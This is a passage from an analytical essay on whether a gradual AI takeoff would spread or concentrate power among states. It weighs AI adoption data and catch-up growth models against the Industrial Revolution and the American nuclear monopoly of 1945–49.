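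Ding replied that he measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, and that by this standard Japan's challenge was real. He wrote that at its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had about 85% of US output per person and 71% of total US output. Those two figures cannot come from the same measure, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of US output per person would give it only about 43% of total US output. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates, at which a very strong yen inflated Japan's output. Kang's objection is therefore still partly right, since Japan might have become more productive than the United States but was unlikely to become the larger economy.

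Population also complicates the American case, because by 1900 the United States had nearly twice as many people as Britain. It does not explain Britain's earlier rise, since France had far more people in 1800. Most likely, wide use of new technology raises output per person, and population determines how much power that brings. Kang concluded that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could match the US economy with a quarter of the income per person. Ding answered that large populations are expensive to support and police, and that China, with about 65% of US output, is still further from matching the United States than Japan was at its peak.

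Drezner's last complaint was that if a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread, the causes of a shift in power lie too far in the past for any politician to act on. Ding was unapologetic, replying that his job was to find the answer and that policymakers could work out what to do with it. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, but he also thinks its government worries too much about leaks and should not turn away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers.

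The long delay is a bigger problem when the theory is applied to a takeoff lasting only a few years. No country could rebuild its universities in that time, so the engineers it already has would matter most, unless AI can do their work. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. If so, a country short of engineers could rent AI to do engineering work, and the main advantage Ding sees for the United States would shrink. Access to AI systems and the means to pay for them would then matter more.

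### How many people use AI

The broadest comparison of AI use by country comes from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies, using anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's software, adjusted for the devices people own and for use on phones. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The uncertainty about China is unfortunate because its comparison with the United States matters most for the balance of power.

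Figures for four periods are now available. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) gives those for 2025, and its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) gives those for early 2026. The latest figures are in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
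|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The divide between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has hardly changed. In late 2025, adoption grew by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Microsoft described the North's growth as nearly twice as fast, but adoption in both had grown by about 8% of its starting level. The gap in points almost always widens in the early years of a technology, when use is growing everywhere from different starting levels.

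If the South keeps gaining users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level toward the end of 2028, about three and a half years after the North did. The estimate is rough, partly because the later figures cover quarters rather than half-years and so miss some people who use AI only occasionally.

The countries with the highest rates of AI use are not the ones that build the leading models. The United States ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), reporting on the same figures, puts the United Arab Emirates first at 73.3% and Singapore second at 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 40.6% in three months, while Japan reached only 24.7%.

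Lack of access explains much of the low use in poor countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* of November 2025 estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI: electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. The gap in use is widest in countries where output per person is below $20,000. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little online text, have fewer AI users than their income and internet access would predict. Microsoft thought AI's better performance in Asian languages had helped adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

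### How much they use it for

These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they do with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs a team of AI agents all day. The number of users is therefore a better measure of access than of intensity of use in Comin and Mestieri's sense, and intensity is what separated rich countries from poor ones in the twentieth century.

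Estimates of how widely American businesses use AI depend heavily on the measure. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) reports that about 40% of US workers used generative AI at work and 45% of businesses had a paid AI subscription. But only about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4% two years earlier. Ding's theory concerns this last kind of use, which had barely begun in the United States.

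There is less evidence comparing countries. The council cites the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, which found the most use per person in Israel and Singapore. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index cannot compare the two main rivals, the United States and China. The council also reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%. The United States produced only 19% of the traffic to ChatGPT.

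AI has so far reached poorer countries even faster than the recent technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, at least where people have electricity and an internet connection. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within three years more than one in eight working-age people in the Global South were using some form of generative AI. It is still unknown whether use will settle at a lower level in poorer countries than in richer ones. Comin and Mestieri could measure intensity of use only because their data covered enough of each technology's adoption curve to show it flattening, and the curves for AI are still rising.

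The usage ranking is also a poor guide to power. The United Arab Emirates could use AI very well and still have too few people to become a great power, as Kang's point about Japan suggests. The American position is stronger than 21st place implies, because a third of its working-age population is a very large number of people, and it has the engineers and most of the companies that build on the leading models. Ding found that American firms were ahead of Chinese ones in adopting digital technology and that the United States had more software engineering skill to draw on. His book came out in 2024, however, and the comparison may have changed in the two years since.

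### A second great divergence

Historians use the term Great Divergence for the widening of income gaps between countries after the Industrial Revolution. In a report, the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another, but does not really answer the question. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, China second and the European Union third. The report is also political, with a long section on President Trump's policies for "American AI dominance".

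The council lists forecasts that AI will raise US output by between about 1% and 45% over ten years. Goldman Sachs, near the middle, expected 7% for the world as a whole. Gains of that size would not transform the balance of power, even if they differed greatly between countries. If the United States gained 7% and China nothing, China's economy would fall from 65% of the size of the American one to about 61%. If the United States gained 45% instead, it would fall to 45%. That would be a major change, but it assumes that China makes no use of AI for a decade. The council did not analyze AI that can do every human task, although it noted Robin Hanson's estimate that such AI would raise growth to 45% a year.

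Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) project shares of world output to 2100 in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. In their model, investment flows to the countries with the best technology. In the scenario with transformative AI, the United States has 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China has 16.9%. They call this long-run US economic hegemony, but the American share would be about the same as it is today, and far below the half of world output that, in Davidson's argument, a country needs before it can outgrow everyone else. The result depends on their assumption that the United States keeps its technological lead over China throughout the century.

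The gap between rich and poor countries could grow much more. Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The essay considers what would happen if AI sped up growth in the leading economies and poor countries got the same boost some years later.

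Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the mathematics. He treats an economy as a long list of tasks, of which machines do a share f and people do the rest. Output is

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers. While f is small, the number of workers limits output. As f approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on machines, and an economy can use its machines to build more of them, so growth speeds up. In his central case, the leading economies go from today's level of automation to full automation in 15 years and then grow by 18% a year. Poor countries follow exactly the same path, ten years later.

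He expects a delay because a company automates a job only when a machine is cheaper than a worker. In his example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who pays $65,000 for the same work would save $15,000, but one in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and have less reliable electricity. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in one country than in another, their cost has to halve just over three times to make up the difference, which takes about ten years if it halves every three years.

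After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. This is roughly the effect of missing ten years of growth at 18% a year. Incomes still rise everywhere in the model. Depending on later growth, the gap may then stay, fade as the leaders slow down, widen rapidly, or close because poor countries grow faster.

The ten-year delay is a guess. Coefficient Giving bases it partly on Comin and Mestieri's work, saying that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones. In their 2017 paper, however, six years is the average time across all countries between the internet's invention and its arrival, and the gap between the West and the rest is three or four years on their trend lines. Latham-Proença chose a longer delay because he was thinking of intensive use in production rather than arrival.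 But a delay is the wrong way to represent less intensive use. In his model, every country eventually automates fully, whereas Comin and Mestieri found that some countries could use a technology less than others for as long as it lasted. His model may therefore overstate how well poor countries would do.

It may also be too dramatic, because it assumes that robots will soon do most physical work. The essay concedes that if AI automates only office work, the boom will end sooner, and poor countries with many young workers could specialize in making physical goods. Many economists expect AI to add only a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth.

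Even the dramatic version is weak evidence on whether one great power will dominate. The essay leaves China out of the lagging group, and Chinese factories already use many robots. If China automated two years after the United States and both then grew by 18% a year, China's economy would be about 28% smaller than without the delay. That would be a serious handicap, but China would still be a rival. A country ten years behind would have much less chance of resisting either the United States or China.

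## The Industrial Revolution as a test case

People who expect gradual progress to spread power often cite the Industrial Revolution, and Christiano's slogan amounts to a repeat of it at 10 to 100 times the speed. Technology advanced slowly, rivals copied Britain's machines, and no state took over the world. Yet by 1914 Europeans and their descendants overseas controlled most of the world's land. The case supports the gradualists much less when one looks at India or China rather than only at the leading powers.

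### Slow growth and slower steam

Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution was modest by today's standards. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) estimates that output grew by 1.2% a year from 1770 to 1800, 1.6% from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3% from 1830 to 1860. Even at 2.3%, output takes about 30 years to double, compared with four years in Christiano's "slow" takeoff. Much of the growth came from a larger population, since output per worker rose by only 16% in the fifty years after 1770. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) similarly estimate that English productivity grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

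James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these figures for the horsepower in use:

| Year | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

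Early steam engines burned so much coal that a water wheel was often cheaper. Watt's engine needed less than half as much coal as its predecessors for the same work, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed less than half as much as Watt's. But high pressure required better boilers, which were economical in textile mills only from the 1840s. One horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 in 1870. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

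Crafts estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and nearly 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. The main benefit came at least 80 years after Watt's patent. If AI followed the same course 10 to 100 times faster, the delay would be between about ten months and eight years.

### Where the world's goods came from

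The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, including handicrafts as well as factory goods. Several later works reprint his figures, including Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and Clingingsmith and Williamson's *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (2005). kwharbaugh's blog post *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005) copies a longer series from Paul Kennedy's 1987 book of the same name. The figures in these three sources agree where they overlap.

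| Share of world manufacturing (%) | Britain | United States | Germany | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
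| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 | – | 3.6 | 1.4 |

China and India made more than half of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than a tenth in 1900. Britain's share grew twelvefold by 1880 but never reached a quarter. Kennedy explains in *The Eclipse of the Non-European World* that Asia's early lead came from its enormous number of peasants and craftsmen. Bairoch also estimated manufacturing output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain rose from 10 in 1750 to 115 in 1913, while China fell from 8 to 3 and India from 7 to 2.

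Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which prints that index, calls the data "far from perfect", and the early numbers for Asia are especially rough. The blogger found it hard to believe that Britain had doubled its share between 1830 and 1860, and suspected that the later figure included India's output. But Bairoch's index for Britain alone rises from 25 to 64 over the same years, so the doubling is consistent with his other estimates.

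India's decline had causes besides British machines. Clingingsmith and Williamson point out that India's share of world manufacturing output fell by almost seven percentage points between 1750 and 1830, mostly before British factory goods arrived in quantity. They blame the breakup of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts, which made grain expensive and pushed up wages. Between 1765 and 1810, Indian wages more than doubled relative to the price of cloth, so Indian weavers lost foreign customers. Cheap factory cloth then took much of the home market between about 1810 and 1860, while India's British rulers kept the country open to imports. In the early eighteenth century, by contrast, Parliament had shut Indian cloth out of England to protect English producers.

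### Steamers on the Yangtze

The economic historian Philip Hoffman reports in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Both figures include Europe itself, which is 8% of the world's land, and former colonies such as the United States. When Hoffman recalculated the figures, he got almost the same result for 1914 but 36% to 51% for 1800, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they really controlled. Europeans therefore gained between a third and a half of the world's land in little more than a century.

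These figures are a poor measure of any one state's strength. They count the independent United States as European and give an acre of Siberia the same weight as an acre of Bengal. Even the British Empire, the largest, held a little under a quarter of the world's land in 1914.

The First Opium War of 1839–42 shows how industry gave a European state greater military reach. Chinese officials seized and destroyed Indian opium that British merchants were selling in China, and Britain responded by sending a fleet. A large sailing warship could bombard a coastal fort, but in a river it depended on wind and tide and easily ran aground. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer built at Birkenhead, needed only about six feet of water and could move against the current. In 1841 it helped destroy forts and war junks on the approaches to Canton.

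The next year, steamers towed the big sailing ships up the Yangtze. British troops took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. Chinese shipwrights had already copied the steamers' paddle wheels, but they had no engines, so men inside the boats turned the wheels. In August 1842 the Qing government gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

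Steam was only part of Britain's advantage. Sailing ships carried most of the guns, and British soldiers had better muskets and training. But steam brought that force to a place where the Qing court could not ignore it.

China's economic size did little to protect it from Britain. In 1830 its share of world manufacturing was three times Britain's. In 1860, when British and French troops entered Beijing at the end of a second war, China's and Britain's shares were about equal. Most of what China made was handmade cloth and other consumer goods, which did not help it fight gunboats. Britain won its first war against China with roughly a tenth of world manufacturing, far below Davidson's threshold of half of world output.

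The engines of the steamer *Nemesis* had about 120 horsepower, less than a thousandth of the steam power in British industry in 1830. Steam had hardly begun to affect British productivity, yet a few steamers could change the course of a war. So even if economists are right that a general-purpose technology takes decades to transform an economy, whoever leads in it may gain a military advantage much sooner.

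### Britain tries to keep its machines

Parliament tried to stop the new technology from leaving Britain. An act of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and a craftsman abroad who ignored an order to return could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Parliament banned the export of tools for making woolen and silk cloth in 1750 and tools for cotton and linen in 1774, then extended the bans to textile machines, models and plans in 1781.

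None of this worked for long. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had opened a similar spinning mill near Düsseldorf, which he named Cromford after Arkwright's mill in England. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown bought copies of English spinning machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, emigrated in 1789, rebuilt the machinery from memory, and had it spinning cotton by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's company later sold engines and machinery across the Continent.

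British manufacturers also disagreed about the bans. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep machines from their foreign competitors. Davidson expects a similar conflict in any country that leads in AI. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824, then licensed the export of some machines, and lifted the remaining restrictions on machinery in 1843. After that, British companies openly equipped foreign mills, and British investors helped pay for American railroads.

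Kokotajlo mentions England's bans as an attempt to hoard innovations, and says they failed because an entire economy is much leakier than an AI project. He is probably right that a small project is easier to guard than an industry with thousands of workers. But Slater's case suggests that one emigrant can be enough to transfer a technology if he understands the whole process, as no single engineer could with the F-35.

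The bans may still have delayed some rivals. Germany got its first such mill 15 years after Arkwright's patent, and the United States got its first after 21 years. At 10 to 100 times the speed, those delays would shrink to between about two months and two years. The original delays concern only one industry, and they are shorter than the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thought an industrial-era state would have needed to conquer the world.

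### Rivals that caught up

Bairoch estimates that the United States passed Britain in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and that Germany did between 1900 and 1913. A table in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* gives Germany a wider lead in 1913 than Bairoch does, with 17.7% of world industrial production against Britain's 14.0%. It also shows German coal output rising from about a quarter of Britain's in the early 1860s to about two-thirds in the early 1900s.

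Germany overtook Britain in total industrial output because it had more people. In 1913 it scored 85 on Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, while Britain scored 115. The United States scored 126 and had by far the largest total output.

Historians give several reasons for this success, which are hard to separate. Both countries had plenty of coal, widespread literacy, and large home markets, which they protected with tariffs. Gerschenkron stressed the German banks, which lent to industry on a scale that British banks did not, while Ding emphasizes the broad training of American engineers. Both countries also governed themselves, while India, under British rule, could not protect its weavers with tariffs or choose which industries to support.

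Japan's experience suggests that control over tariffs was useful but not essential. The United States used steam warships to press Japan into opening two ports in 1854, and later treaties denied Japan full control of its tariffs until 1911. In 1868 samurai overthrew the shogun in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within about five years the new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and a national land tax, and sent many of its leaders on a long tour of the United States and Europe. It hired foreign engineers and teachers and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could.

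China had started earlier, in 1861, when Qing dynasty officials began a program they called "self-strengthening". Provincial leaders built an arsenal in Shanghai and a naval shipyard in Fuzhou with foreign help, and bought two German battleships that were larger than anything in the Japanese navy. But the program had little central direction. In 1877 officials bought the country's first commercial railway, a short line near Shanghai, and tore it up. Different regions kept their own fleets, so when China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894, China's northern fleet fought almost alone. It lost five ships at the Battle of the Yalu, and Japan lost none.

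Japan defeated China even though China's share of world manufacturing was still more than twice Japan's in 1900. It then defeated Russia in 1904–05, although in Bairoch's index of total industrial potential, as kwharbaugh reprints it, Japan scored 13 in 1900 and Russia 48. Britain helped Japan because it wanted a counterweight to Russia. Britain had built Japan's best battleships and had been its ally since 1902, and Japan paid for much of the war with loans from London and New York. Rivalry among the leading powers thus helped a follower get weapons and money that a single dominant power might have withheld.

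Historians disagree about why China fell short. Mary Wright argued in the 1950s that the Qing could not build a modern state without undermining the Confucian order they wanted to preserve. Benjamin Elman later answered that China's arsenals compared well with Japan's into the 1880s, and that people came to see the program as a failure only after the defeat. Others stress the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed at least 20 million people, and the government's lack of money. Clingingsmith and Williamson quote an estimate that the rulers of eighteenth-century India took half the harvest or more, while China's took only 5 to 6%.

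Central control explains the difference between Japan and China more convincingly than Horowitz's theory does. Japan's new rulers could tax and command the whole country, while the Qing relied on provincial leaders who raised much of their own money and troops. Horowitz's theory could account for Japan, which had just changed its regime, but it also implies that the two major defeats the Qing had suffered by 1860 should have made China more flexible.

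### Did technology decide it?

Hoffman doubts that industrialization explains why Europe conquered the world. Europeans already held at least 35% of the world's land in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. By then, their ships had been preying on Asian trade for three hundred years. The Portuguese captured the port of Malacca although the defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one, and in 1568 their fortress there withstood a siege by a force ten times as large as their own.

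Having gunpowder weapons can't explain Europe's conquests either, since the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians all had them early on. Hoffman's answer is that Europeans kept improving theirs. *Disputing how Europe conquered the world* (Power, 2019) describes his idea of a "tournament", a contest in which the hope of a prize drives rivals to enormous efforts. Europe, unlike China and the Ottoman Empire, was divided among many competing rulers. In an essay for Time, Hoffman traced the pattern back to the warlords of medieval Europe, whose constant fighting selected leaders who were good at war.

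If Hoffman is right, multipolarity within Europe was one cause of European domination elsewhere, because the competition that kept any one state from ruling Europe also made European states more dangerous to outsiders.

Hoffman's definition of technology weakens his argument. He includes everything that made victory more likely, from weapons to training, supply and administration. This is sensible for describing how armies win, but it makes it hard to say whether technology or institutions mattered more, because he counts much of what institutions do as technology.

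Finance and politics were important in India. The East India Company conquered most of the subcontinent before 1820, without steamships. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and it paid them largely from Indian taxes. It also benefited from divisions among the states that had replaced the Mughal Empire.

Industry better explains what happened after 1840. European traders had spent three centuries on the coast of China unable to dictate terms to its rulers, and as late as 1870 Europeans held little of Africa apart from Algeria, the far south and scattered coastal settlements. Steamers, rapid-firing rifles and quinine, which protected against malaria, then helped them take nearly all the rest within a few decades. Rivalry and finance help to explain why Europeans were the ones trying to conquer other continents, but much of their later success came from industrial technology.

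### A few powers and everyone else

Britain was the strongest industrial state for most of the nineteenth century, but it never came close to ruling the others. At its peak in 1880, Britain made 23% of the world's manufactures, while the United States, Germany, France and Russia together made about 39%. It had the best navy but only a small army, and it needed French help to defeat Russia in the Crimean War of the 1850s. By 1913 it was third in manufacturing. Gradual progress and fast copying produced a multipolar world among the leading states, as the gradualist claim predicts, but that world was not peaceful.

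For most other peoples, the balance of power mainly determined which empire would rule them. In 1884–85 the powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. In 1898 British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and the two governments nearly went to war. France backed down, and the Sudan came under British control.

Rivalry sometimes protected weaker states. Siam, now Thailand, survived between British Burma and French Indochina, although it had to give up territory to both empires. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), Hoffman says that only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had really escaped becoming European colonies by 1914. That list omits Siam and Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with an army that carried many European rifles. Ethiopia had almost no arms industry, but it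 could buy the weapons it needed because several European states were competing for influence there.

The United States did pass half of world manufacturing in 1945, after the war had ruined its competitors. Kennedy, in the passages that kwharbaugh reprints, calls this position "artificially high". The United States then helped western Europe and Japan recover, and its share fell to 45% by 1953 and 31.5% by 1980. American production held up even as the share fell. American factories made 6.65 million cars in 1960, 52% of the world's total, and 6.9 million in 1980, 23% of the total. Davidson's leader could not help its rivals like this without risking its lead.

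Poorer countries caught up much later than Germany and the United States. Bénétrix and his coauthors find that rapid industrialization in the poorer parts of the world had its roots in the late nineteenth century but peaked between 1950 and 1973, when most of the colonies were becoming independent. That peak began about 180 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. If technology advanced ten times faster, the delay would be 18 years, and if it advanced a hundred times faster, less than two, but only if the end of colonial rule sped up by the same factor.

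## Nuclear weapons and what states do with the time a slow spread gives them

The slow spread of industrial technology gave weaker states decades to respond, and Japan used them far better than China did. The leading states also had that time. Britain tried to stop its machines from being exported, and several empires divided up Africa. Time alone favors neither side, because a rival can use it to arm, find allies, steal designs or attack before the leader gets stronger, while the leader can cut off supplies, write rules that suit it, and offer protection to states that might otherwise join its rivals.

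### Do states gang up on the strongest?

Realists are scholars who think states must protect themselves because no world government will. Many of them expect weaker states to use their time well. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states imitate the most successful power and "balance" against it, by building up their own forces or forming alliances, because a state that grows too strong endangers everyone. European states did both against Napoleon and later against Germany.

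Robert Gilpin gave another reason to expect leaders to decline in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state pays for the armies and alliances that maintain its order, and this expense tends to grow. Meanwhile its technology and methods spread to states that don't carry the same burden, so its lead shrinks even if it makes no mistakes. Gilpin did not expect the decline to be peaceful. A declining leader is tempted to fight while it can still win, and in his account a great war has usually settled who leads next.

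Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that balancing stops making sense once a leader is far enough ahead. A coalition can stop a state that is still rising toward dominance, but against one that is already dominant it would have to be enormous, and each member would want the others to pay for it. A country that armed on its own would also frighten its neighbors long before it worried the leader. They were writing about the United States, which then accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending and was an ocean away from every other major power. No alliance formed against it in the fifteen years after the Soviet Union collapsed, although several realists had predicted one.

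In 2007, Wohlforth and eight colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 years of international politics and found that one state came to dominate about as often as a balance of power held. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, partly by bribing and dividing the coalitions against it.

China's recent rise fits Waltz better. China has armed itself rather than recruiting a grand alliance, and took about a quarter of a century to become a serious military rival to the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth may still be right about the threshold. If so, a gradual takeoff gives rivals a period in which balancing would work, but they have to notice the danger and act before the period ends.

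### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest any state has come to a monopoly on a decisive weapon, yet the United States did not dominate the world. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists came close to winning the civil war in China.

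The American stockpile was tiny at first. These are the declassified American figures for the end of each year, with outside estimates for the Soviet Union:

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

Getting the bombs to their targets was just as uncertain. In early 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. In May 1949 a committee of officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing across western Europe. The United States had also shrunk its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947, far too few to occupy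 the Soviet Union.

American leaders also held back for political reasons. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said these leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they didn't want another war or the reputation of an aggressor.

It is hard to say how much this restraint mattered on its own. Until 1948 the United States probably lacked the means to impose its will on the Soviet Union, whatever its leaders wanted. After that, it had both a large stockpile and no nuclear-armed rival for a year at most. In 1955 it had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and still did not attack, but by then a handful of Soviet bombs could have destroyed cities in America or western Europe.

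American officials used the time to try to protect their lead. In 1946 Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The same year, the United States proposed to put nuclear materials under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The American and British governments also tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb.

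### What the spies saved

Espionage helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

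The saving was limited because the design was only a small part of the work. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and processing plants, and it was very short of uranium until it found enough in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one of their own that was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful.

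If Holloway is right, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spies, instead of four. At the rate its stockpile was growing, the United States would by then have had several hundred bombs, and the Soviet Union could not have replied in kind. An extra year or two matters much more near the end of a monopoly than at the beginning because the stockpile is larger by then.

The United States also misjudged how long it had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The United States found out when one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. An advance in AI software would leave no such physical evidence.

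### Why only nine states have the bomb

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, said in 2004 that by some estimates forty or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the small number.

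Cost only partly explains which countries built nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. More than 80% of that went to plants that made the nuclear material, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Few countries could have afforded such a project in the 1940s. But Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs on small budgets, while much richer countries such as Germany and Japan never tried to finish one after the war.

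Those rich countries had American protection. A state that trusts an ally to defend it has less need for a bomb, and the ally can threaten to withdraw its protection if the state builds one. The United States used that threat to help stop a South Korean program in the 1970s, and it pressed Taiwan to shut down its program in 1988. An alliance doesn't always stop a state from building a bomb. France was an American ally too, but President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris.

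India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main supplier countries then agreed on common limits on nuclear exports. These limits made a bomb harder to get, but states could still acquire the technology in other ways. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium enrichment from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

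Nuclear weapons programs have nevertheless become slower. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, calculated in 2012 that successful programs took about seven years if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. Of ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded. He attributed most of the delay and failure to bad management by authoritarian rulers who interfered with their scientists, so export controls can't explain all of the slowdown.

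The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and almost every country has joined. It recognizes as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, and all other members promise not to build one and accept inspections. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked on one while they were members. But inspections make a secret program riskier, and a state that can see its neighbor has no program has less reason to start its own.

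For the countries most able to build a bomb, American protection and pressure probably mattered most. Export controls mattered more for poorer countries that needed foreign equipment. Governments have also used force. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack on Iraq delayed an Iraqi bomb less than it seemed to, because Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more money and people into a secret program.

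### What a small arsenal can do

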